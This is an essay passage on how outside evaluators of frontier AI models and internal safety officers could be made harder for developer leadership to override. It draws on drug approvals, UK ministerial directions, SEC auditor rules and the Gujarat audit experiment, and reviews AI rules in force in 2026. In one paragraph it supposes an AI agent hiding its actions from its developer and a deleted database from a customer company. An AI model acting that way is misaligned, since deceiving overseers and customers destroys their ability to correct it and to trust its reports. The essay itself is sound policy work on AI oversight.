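In November 2020 a committee of outside experts voted almost unanimously against approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The evidence that it helped patients was inconclusive. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect measure while it runs another study. The measure here was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

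Three of the advisers resigned that week. Joel Perlmutter, who had voted against the drug, left on Tuesday and David Knopman on Wednesday, according to Fox Business' *Third member of US FDA advisory panel resigns over Alzheimer's drug approval*. Knopman had not voted, because he had worked on the drug's trials, but he called the approval a "sham process", Newser reports. On Thursday Aaron Kesselheim sent a resignation letter to Janet Woodcock, the agency's acting head and the official behind the eteplirsen approval. He complained that the FDA had switched to accelerated approval at the last minute, so the committee had judged the drug by different criteria from the agency's, WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval* reports.

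Biogen's share price rose by more than a third on the day the FDA approved the drug, and the agency did not reverse its decision. At first, this looked like another case of experts protesting and losing.

But Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decides for itself what to pay for. In April 2022 it restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, citing the lower standard of evidence behind accelerated approval. Private insurers also restricted coverage. Biogen cut the price from $56,000 a year to about $28,000 but still abandoned the drug in 2024.

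The resignations probably mattered less to this outcome than the committee's vote. Medicare objected to the quality of the evidence, as the committee had done publicly seven months before the approval. A commentary described by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, gave the advisers' concerns and the drug's cost as reasons for Medicare to conduct a national review of the drug. There is no good way to tell whether Medicare would have decided differently if all three advisers had stayed.

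Medicare also had a strong financial reason to look closely. If half a million patients had taken the drug at its original price, it would have cost $28 billion a year. Medicare therefore already had reason to hesitate, and the advisers gave it a respectable argument for refusing to pay.

As with eteplirsen, the refusal to pay hurt the drug's maker and not the officials who had overruled the experts. At an AI developer, the leadership that overruled an evaluator would bear the loss itself, but no AI customer has a position like Medicare's. Medicare and the advisers also wanted to know much the same thing, whether the drug worked. A business buying an AI model mainly wants to know whether it will do the job, and the catastrophic risk that METR evaluates has little bearing on that.

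### When an audience is likely to act

| Case | How clear was the verdict? | When did the public hear it? | Who could act? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's board, 2022 | An 8–4 vote, then nine resignations | Before there was a product | Police forces, cities, shareholders | A pause, then further research |
| Aducanumab's advisers, 2020–21 | A nearly unanimous vote, then three resignations | The vote came before approval, the resignations after | Medicare and private insurers | Restricted coverage |
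| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | It declined to assess the model | On the day of release | Customers, staff and the press | No known reaction |
| METR on Anthropic's report on automated research, 2026 | It rejected the argument but accepted the conclusion | Three months after release | Customers, staff and the press | A revised report, but no known reaction from customers |

Two successes and two failures can't prove much, especially since the cases differ in many other ways, but they are consistent with a few conditions that are plausible for independent reasons.

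Clarity matters because most audiences have to make a simple choice. "We agree that the risk is low but not with your reasons" doesn't help a purchasing manager much in deciding whether to buy the model. An honest evaluator can't always give a plain yes or no, but it can announce before testing which results would lead it to withhold its endorsement. A customer could then recognise a refusal without interpreting a long report, and leadership would find it harder to claim that the evaluator had changed its standards.

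An expected refusal can cost a developer as much as a surprising one, even though the share price reacts less. Suppose a developer would be worth $10 billion less if an evaluator refused to endorse its model than if it endorsed it. If investors think a refusal has a 20 per cent chance, the refusal takes $8 billion off the company's value, because the price already reflects the other $2 billion. If they think the chance is 90 per cent, the refusal takes off only $1 billion, but an endorsement would have added $9 billion. In both cases, failing to satisfy the evaluator leaves the company worth $10 billion less than it would have been. A small fall in the share price after a refusal therefore doesn't show that the refusal cost the company little. It might also mean that investors thought the evaluator refused everybody. They would then learn nothing from the refusal, and the $10 billion difference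 would shrink too.

An evaluator has to publish its verdict before its audience makes a decision, which can be well after the release. Aducanumab was already on the market when Medicare decided whether to pay for it. A business that signed a one-year contract for an AI model in February can do little about a critical review in May, but it can use the review when the contract comes up for renewal. Staff and journalists, however, are most attentive around the launch, so an evaluator that wants to influence them has to publish by then.

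An audience's power depends on how much of the developer's business it controls and how long it would hold out. Suppose leadership can launch now without an endorsement or wait D days and get one. Launching now gains D days of sales. But if customers who account for a share f of those sales would then stay away for T days, the launch also loses f × T days' worth of sales. With sales spread evenly, waiting is better for leadership if

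f × T > D

A 20-week boycott costs a developer more than a two-week delay only if f, the boycotters' share of its sales, is more than a tenth. Medicare passed this test easily, since most people with Alzheimer's are over 65 and its restrictions were still in place when Biogen gave up on the drug. Few individual AI customers are likely to account for a tenth of a large developer's sales, but a cloud company that resells the model to thousands of businesses might, as might a group of large customers acting together.

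Customers may not want to stop using a model even when an outside evaluator warns that it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, spread evenly over 100 million people and businesses. The expected damage is $10 million, but each customer's share is only 10 cents. A company that saves thousands of dollars a month with the model will keep using it, even if it fully understands the risk.

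An evaluator can sometimes give customers a reason to care about a risk by reporting a fault that would hurt them too. An agent that hides its actions from its developer might also hide a deleted database from the company using it, and that company would want to know. This works for risks that first show up in small accidents. It is much less useful for the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because almost none of the harm would fall on customers. Evaluators have to rely mainly on regulators and staff for that risk, unless the law gives customers or insurers a reason to care.

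Competition weakens the reaction further. A regulator may hesitate to hold back one developer if it thinks a competitor will release a similar model next month. Customers can punish a developer more easily when they can switch to a competitor, but the competitor's model may be just as dangerous. METR's reluctance to compare companies makes it hard for customers to know whether it is.

A group of large customers could address part of this problem by agreeing in advance not to adopt any new frontier model until a named evaluator had tested the final version and published its verdict. A developer's leadership could then estimate the lost sales before choosing a launch date. The agreement would have to cover every developer, or the customers might move to a competitor whose model nobody had evaluated.

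## Rules that make either check harder to override

Customers who agree to wait for an evaluator's verdict can abandon the agreement when a useful enough model appears. A rule is harder to abandon, particularly if a court can enforce it. The mildest rule lets leadership override the evaluator but requires them to record the override in writing. Stricter rules give an evaluator's refusal legal force, or stop a developer from quietly replacing an evaluator who refuses.

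### Putting an override in writing

The British government has a rule of this kind for public spending. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's use of public money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, this officer judges proposals against four standards: regularity (the department has the legal authority and the budget), propriety (the spending meets Parliament's standards of conduct), value for money and feasibility. If a proposal falls short, the procedure has four steps:

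1. The officer tells the minister and considers whether a change to the proposal would solve the problem.
2. If no change would, and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer has to ask for a written direction and name the standard that the proposal fails.
3. If the minister gives the direction, the officer carries it out "without further ado", and the minister becomes responsible for the spending.
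4. The officer promptly sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and to the head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The officer also publishes the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires confidentiality.

The officer has no veto, but the minister can override the objection only by signing a direction that records the override. Even a confidential direction goes to the committee and the watchdog. A direction gives no protection in court if the spending is unlawful.

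The procedure can be quick. In February 2026 Sir Chris Wormald was leaving his post as Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and the proposed settlement was more than his contract required. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, wrote to the Prime Minister that she could not establish in the time available whether the settlement was good value. She also raised a possible conflict of interest, since the Cabinet Secretary manages officials of her rank. Starmer (2026) directed her to proceed the same day. Little did not have to show that the payment would waste money. Likewise, an internal officer at an AI developer who lacked the time to tell whether a model is dangerous could decline to vouch for it without claiming that it is.

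The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) counts 62 ministerial directions between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.4 a year. By April 2024 the total had reached 104, so the rate roughly doubled after 2015. Much of the increase came in 2020, when ministers issued 19 directions, including 14 related to the pandemic, according to Durrant's *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (2021). Murray told Parliament in *Ministerial Powers* (2026) that the Treasury does not publish information on confidential directions, so the recent totals could be too low.

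Once a minister gives a direction, the spending normally goes ahead, because the accounting officer has to carry it out. The National Audit Office did not count exceptions, but its examples fit this pattern. In June 2015 a minister went against the advice of the Cabinet Office's accounting officer and directed the department to give £3 million to the children's charity Kids Company. It received the money and closed shortly afterwards. Other directions turned out well. After one of them, the government went ahead with a £3.4 billion guarantee for British savers in the Icelandic bank Landsbanki, paid out £4.5 billion and had recovered £4.6 billion by January 2016.

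If a direction seldom stops the spending, most of its value must come from the proposals that ministers change or drop to avoid signing one. Durrant writes that ministers who hear such a warning normally pursue other options. That is plausible, but the Treasury told the National Audit Office that it kept no record of cases in which an officer raised concerns but did not ask for a direction, so nobody can say how often the threat worked.

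Accounting officers have often failed to request a ministerial direction. None asked for one on FiReControl, which wasted at least £469 million on a plan to replace local fire service control rooms with regional ones, or on an £11.4 billion programme of NHS computer systems that the government later dismantled. About half of the directions up to 2015 involved less than £20 million, whereas the average major government project cost £2.6 billion. Officials had worried about the charity Kids Company for more than a decade, while seven departments gave it a total of £42 million, before anyone asked for a direction.

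The National Audit Office blamed the officers' incentives, because standing up to a minister could damage their careers. Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, compared asking for a direction to using a nuclear weapon. The chief finance officers of English councils, by contrast, have a statutory duty to report unlawful or unaffordable spending publicly. An official with a duty to object can tell an angry superior that the law required the objection.

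The Treasury's current rules deal with part of this problem. The officer must write an assessment of every project in the government's major projects portfolio against the four standards at a fixed, early stage, and another if the project later departs from the standards or the agreed plan. The department publishes a summary. An officer who approves a project therefore has to give a written judgement too, and an investigator can later compare it with the warnings the officer had received. An AI developer could require its internal officer to write an assessment of every model before staff start using it and another before the public launch.

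For an officer who can only advise, a developer's charter or a law could then add the following rule:

> Leadership may release a model over the officer's written objection only if the chief executive signs an instruction that answers the objection. The company must send both documents to the board and the state attorney general within one business day. It must publish them within 30 days, leaving out anything that would help someone misuse the model.

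Following this rule would take almost no time when the two agree and perhaps a day when they don't, but it could still change leadership's decision. Suppose, as in the worked example, that a two-week delay costs $259 million and that an override would do $500 million of harm if it became known. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of learning that leadership rejected the officer's advice, ignoring it has an expected cost of $100 million, so leadership goes ahead. If the rule raises that chance to nine in ten, the expected cost is $450 million, so leadership waits.

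The rule would fail if the officer were afraid to object, or if leadership claimed it didn't apply to a particular model. Frequent use could also weaken it. Durrant warns that when ministers give many directions, each may receive less scrutiny. Similarly, an officer who objected to every launch would lead the board and the public to expect an instruction each time. The harm also has to affect the person who signs, as the eteplirsen approval showed.

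### Requiring an outside signature

A rule can let an outsider stop a release by making the outsider's signature a legal condition of it. In the United States, for example, a listed company has to file an annual report with accounts that an independent auditor has examined. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept the accounts if the auditor declines to give an opinion or finds them materially wrong, and a stock exchange can eventually remove a company that doesn't file. Auditors have no statutory veto, but refusing to sign has much the same effect.

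In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as the auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, writing that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The share price fell by about a third on the day the news came out, and the company risked removal from the Nasdaq exchange. But a special committee of the board reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management, and another firm, BDO, agreed to take over the audit. The company filed its accounts in February 2025, about six months late.

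Ernst & Young's refusal delayed the filing but couldn't prevent it once another qualified firm was willing to sign. That outcome is reasonable if the first auditor was wrong, but dangerous if the second was too lenient. An AI developer could get around a required signature in the same way, so the requirement needs the rules on changing evaluators described below.

The drafter also has to decide what the evaluator signs. A workable statement would confirm that the evaluator tested the final version, had the time and access it had asked for, and found that the evidence supported the developer's conclusions about named risks. It would not say that the model is safe, which no honest evaluator could promise. The wording about conclusions would have mattered in May and October 2026, when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. METR could have signed both times if the statement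 covered only the conclusion, but if it also covered the argument, METR would have had to refuse until Anthropic improved it. A statement that covers both is better for a drafter who worries about the next model.

Delay would probably be the main cost. In the worked example, three weeks of testing before a launch would cost the developer about $389 million in sales, far more than any evaluator's fee. The developer could avoid much of this delay by giving the evaluator access while its own staff were still testing, though the final version would still need a check. The law would also need a penalty large enough to matter and a clear trigger that covers use by the developer's staff.

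### Explaining a change of evaluator

The SEC's rule on changing auditors partly addresses the problem that a company can look for a more agreeable one. The company must announce the change and report any important disagreement with the old auditor during roughly the past two years, even if they settled it. If it consulted the new auditor about how to treat a particular transaction before hiring them, it may have to disclose that too, which helps investors spot a search for a favourable opinion.

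The company must also show the announcement to its former auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The company then files that letter publicly, so if it falsely claims that they parted amicably, the auditor may contradict it on the public record.

However, the rule doesn't generally require a company to give its reasons for dismissing an auditor, which helps explain why such announcements reveal so little and why the SEC had to ask Blue Wave Group for its reasons. A rule for AI developers should require them to give the reason from the start and allow the former evaluator to reply.

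The rule would also need a broader definition of changing evaluators, because a developer can drop one just by not inviting it again. The rule could apply whenever an organisation that assessed the developer's last major model doesn't assess the next. The developer would then publish a short explanation, such as "METR had no staff available in August", and METR could confirm or dispute it.

This would cost little to run, but it would make inviting an evaluator a bigger commitment. A developer that expected to have to explain itself later might choose a timid evaluator, or none. A drafter can reduce the risk that developers choose none by requiring every large developer to use an evaluator. Vague explanations such as "changing business needs" are harder to prevent, and the former evaluator's reply is probably the best protection against them.

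### Making a withdrawal noisy

A rule requiring the developer to disclose is little use if the developer breaks it, so the drafter might also put a duty on the evaluator. The SEC proposed a similar duty for lawyers in November 2002, after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. A lawyer who found evidence of a serious violation at a listed company would first have to report it inside the company, going up to the board if necessary. An outside lawyer would have to withdraw if the company did not respond properly and the violation was continuing or about to happen and likely to do substantial financial harm. The lawyer would then have to tell the SEC within one business day that the withdrawal was for "professional considerations", and disown any document sent to the SEC that the lawyer believed to be misleading.

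People called this a noisy withdrawal. The regulator would have learned from the notice where to look, but not what the lawyer had found. In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs, but they too would have had to disown misleading documents.

Many lawyers objected that the duty would damage legal privilege and that clients would stop confiding in them. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the requirement to report problems inside the company but left out noisy withdrawal. It proposed an alternative in which the company, not the lawyer, would announce the withdrawal within two business days. It has adopted neither version, so there is no evidence of how well either would work.

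The objection is weaker for AI evaluators because the public needs them mainly for what they can report, whereas a person accused of wrongdoing needs a lawyer to confide in. But evaluators also learn a lot from developers' staff, who might say less if they thought a conversation could lead to a report to the government. A notice that gives no details would limit that risk.

A duty to give notice would stop evaluators from leaving without the regulator's knowledge. It would also partly solve the problem of credible threats. Other developers may see an evaluator that chooses to speak out as a difficult partner, but a legally required notice shows them only that the evaluator obeys the law. The duty could fail if an evaluator never formally withdrew, for example because it let a contract expire, so it should apply whenever an evaluator stops work before giving a verdict, whatever the two sides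 call it.

### Who chooses and pays

The main objection to a required signature is that it would make evaluators worse. A developer that can't launch without a signature has a much stronger reason to find an evaluator that will always sign. Arthur Andersen signed the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the year before the collapse, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Even an honest evaluator might become timid, because a refusal that cost a client $18.5 million a day could bring lawsuits. METR can be blunt about Anthropic partly because its verdicts don't block releases.

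The best experimental evidence on this objection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

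- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

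This is strong evidence against the claim that an outside signature is bound to become worthless, because changing the auditors' incentives restored much of the value it had lost. However, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its utilities, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report.

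The result may not transfer fully to AI. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again and comparing the two numbers. A second evaluator can repeat a test on a saved copy of a model, but cannot as easily check the judgement that the model's risk is acceptable. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and very few organisations can assess whether a frontier model would deceive its developer. Choosing at random from three evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but an inexperienced evaluator would be as likely to be chosen as the best one.

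Repeat checks could work even with a small pool of evaluators. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a falsely favourable verdict would win an evaluator $5 million of extra work, and that getting caught would cost it $20 million in lost contracts. The evaluator would then lose money on average from a false verdict if a repeat check had more than a one-in-four chance of exposing it. A levy on large developers could pay for both the evaluations and the checks.

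If central assignment is too ambitious, someone other than the company's leadership can still choose the evaluators. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could likewise choose the company's evaluators.

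Timidity needs a different remedy, since an evaluator with a guaranteed fee can still fear a lawsuit. A law could protect evaluators from being sued over good-faith verdicts, as long as it didn't protect carelessness. It could also leave other evaluators free to publish their own findings. An evaluator that signed would be embarrassed if three others publicly described a serious flaw.

### What AI rules provide in 2026

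Anthropic's internal rules let a body at arm's length make some of the decisions about outside review. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report and that the model was "highly capable". GovAI called the second condition a very high bar, because it meant a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in areas that affect international security. Version 3.2, in force since 29 April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review whether or not those conditions are met. The trustees also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings, which should help them decide when to request a review.

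The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than leadership to prefer a gentle reviewer. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewer, and the trustees can only accept or reject its choice. A critical review also doesn't block a release. The rule is easy to revise, and Anthropic updated the policy four times between early April and early July 2026. Anthropic had argued that broader review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations could carry it out. GovAI replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. A legal requirement would presumably encourage people even more.

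California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that covers how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to use an evaluator or to publish what the evaluator concluded. It protects employees who assess serious risks and report them, but not outside evaluators.

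SB 53 makes an override punishable only if the release breaks the developer's own framework or the developer misleads the public about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the developer in the worked example earns from its new model in about 78 minutes. The fine alone wouldn't deter anybody, but an official finding that a developer had broken its safety promises might hurt it far more by reducing trust. GovAI notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so breaching its better-known policy might not break the law.

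New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the ban, a developer that released a model after an evaluator had called it unreasonably dangerous would have had difficulty defending itself in court, even though the evaluator would have had no veto.

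The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside evaluation. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that might pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has been through the process, or if an early and open search finds nobody qualified. They must also justify their choice of evaluator to the European Commission's AI Office, or explain why they used none. If the evaluators have made any reports available, signatories must give those to the office too.

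An override would therefore usually be visible to the regulator, though not necessarily to the public. The penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the AI Act. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. Leadership would then prefer a delay costing $259 million to a release that it thought carried more than about a 13 per cent chance of the maximum fine. But an evaluator's refusal doesn't prove a breach, so leadership might well judge the chance of a fine to be below 13 per cent. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

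US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a federal testing programme and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It would not require systems to pass the tests, so a developer's leadership could legally release one that had done very badly, unless Congress later gave the results legal force.

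| Rule | Does it make an override visible? | Does it make an override punishable? | Does it make an override impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, since version 3.2 | To the trustees, if they request a review | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only partly: the public learns how far evaluators took part | Only if the developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with higher fines for repeat violations | No |
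| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Usually to the AI Office | Yes, if the release breaches the AI Act | No, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | To the federal testers | Only if the developer avoids the tests | No |

None of these rules gives an outside evaluator's refusal the force of an auditor's. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware go further, because a court could enforce its committee's right of approval, but they protect an internal officer at one company. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe the evaluators' part in the assessment when they release a model. A short, useful amendment could also require them to print each evaluator's verdict in the evaluator's own words, including a refusal to give one. Leadership could still release the model, but it could no longer cite an evaluator's involvement without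 reporting what the evaluator concluded.
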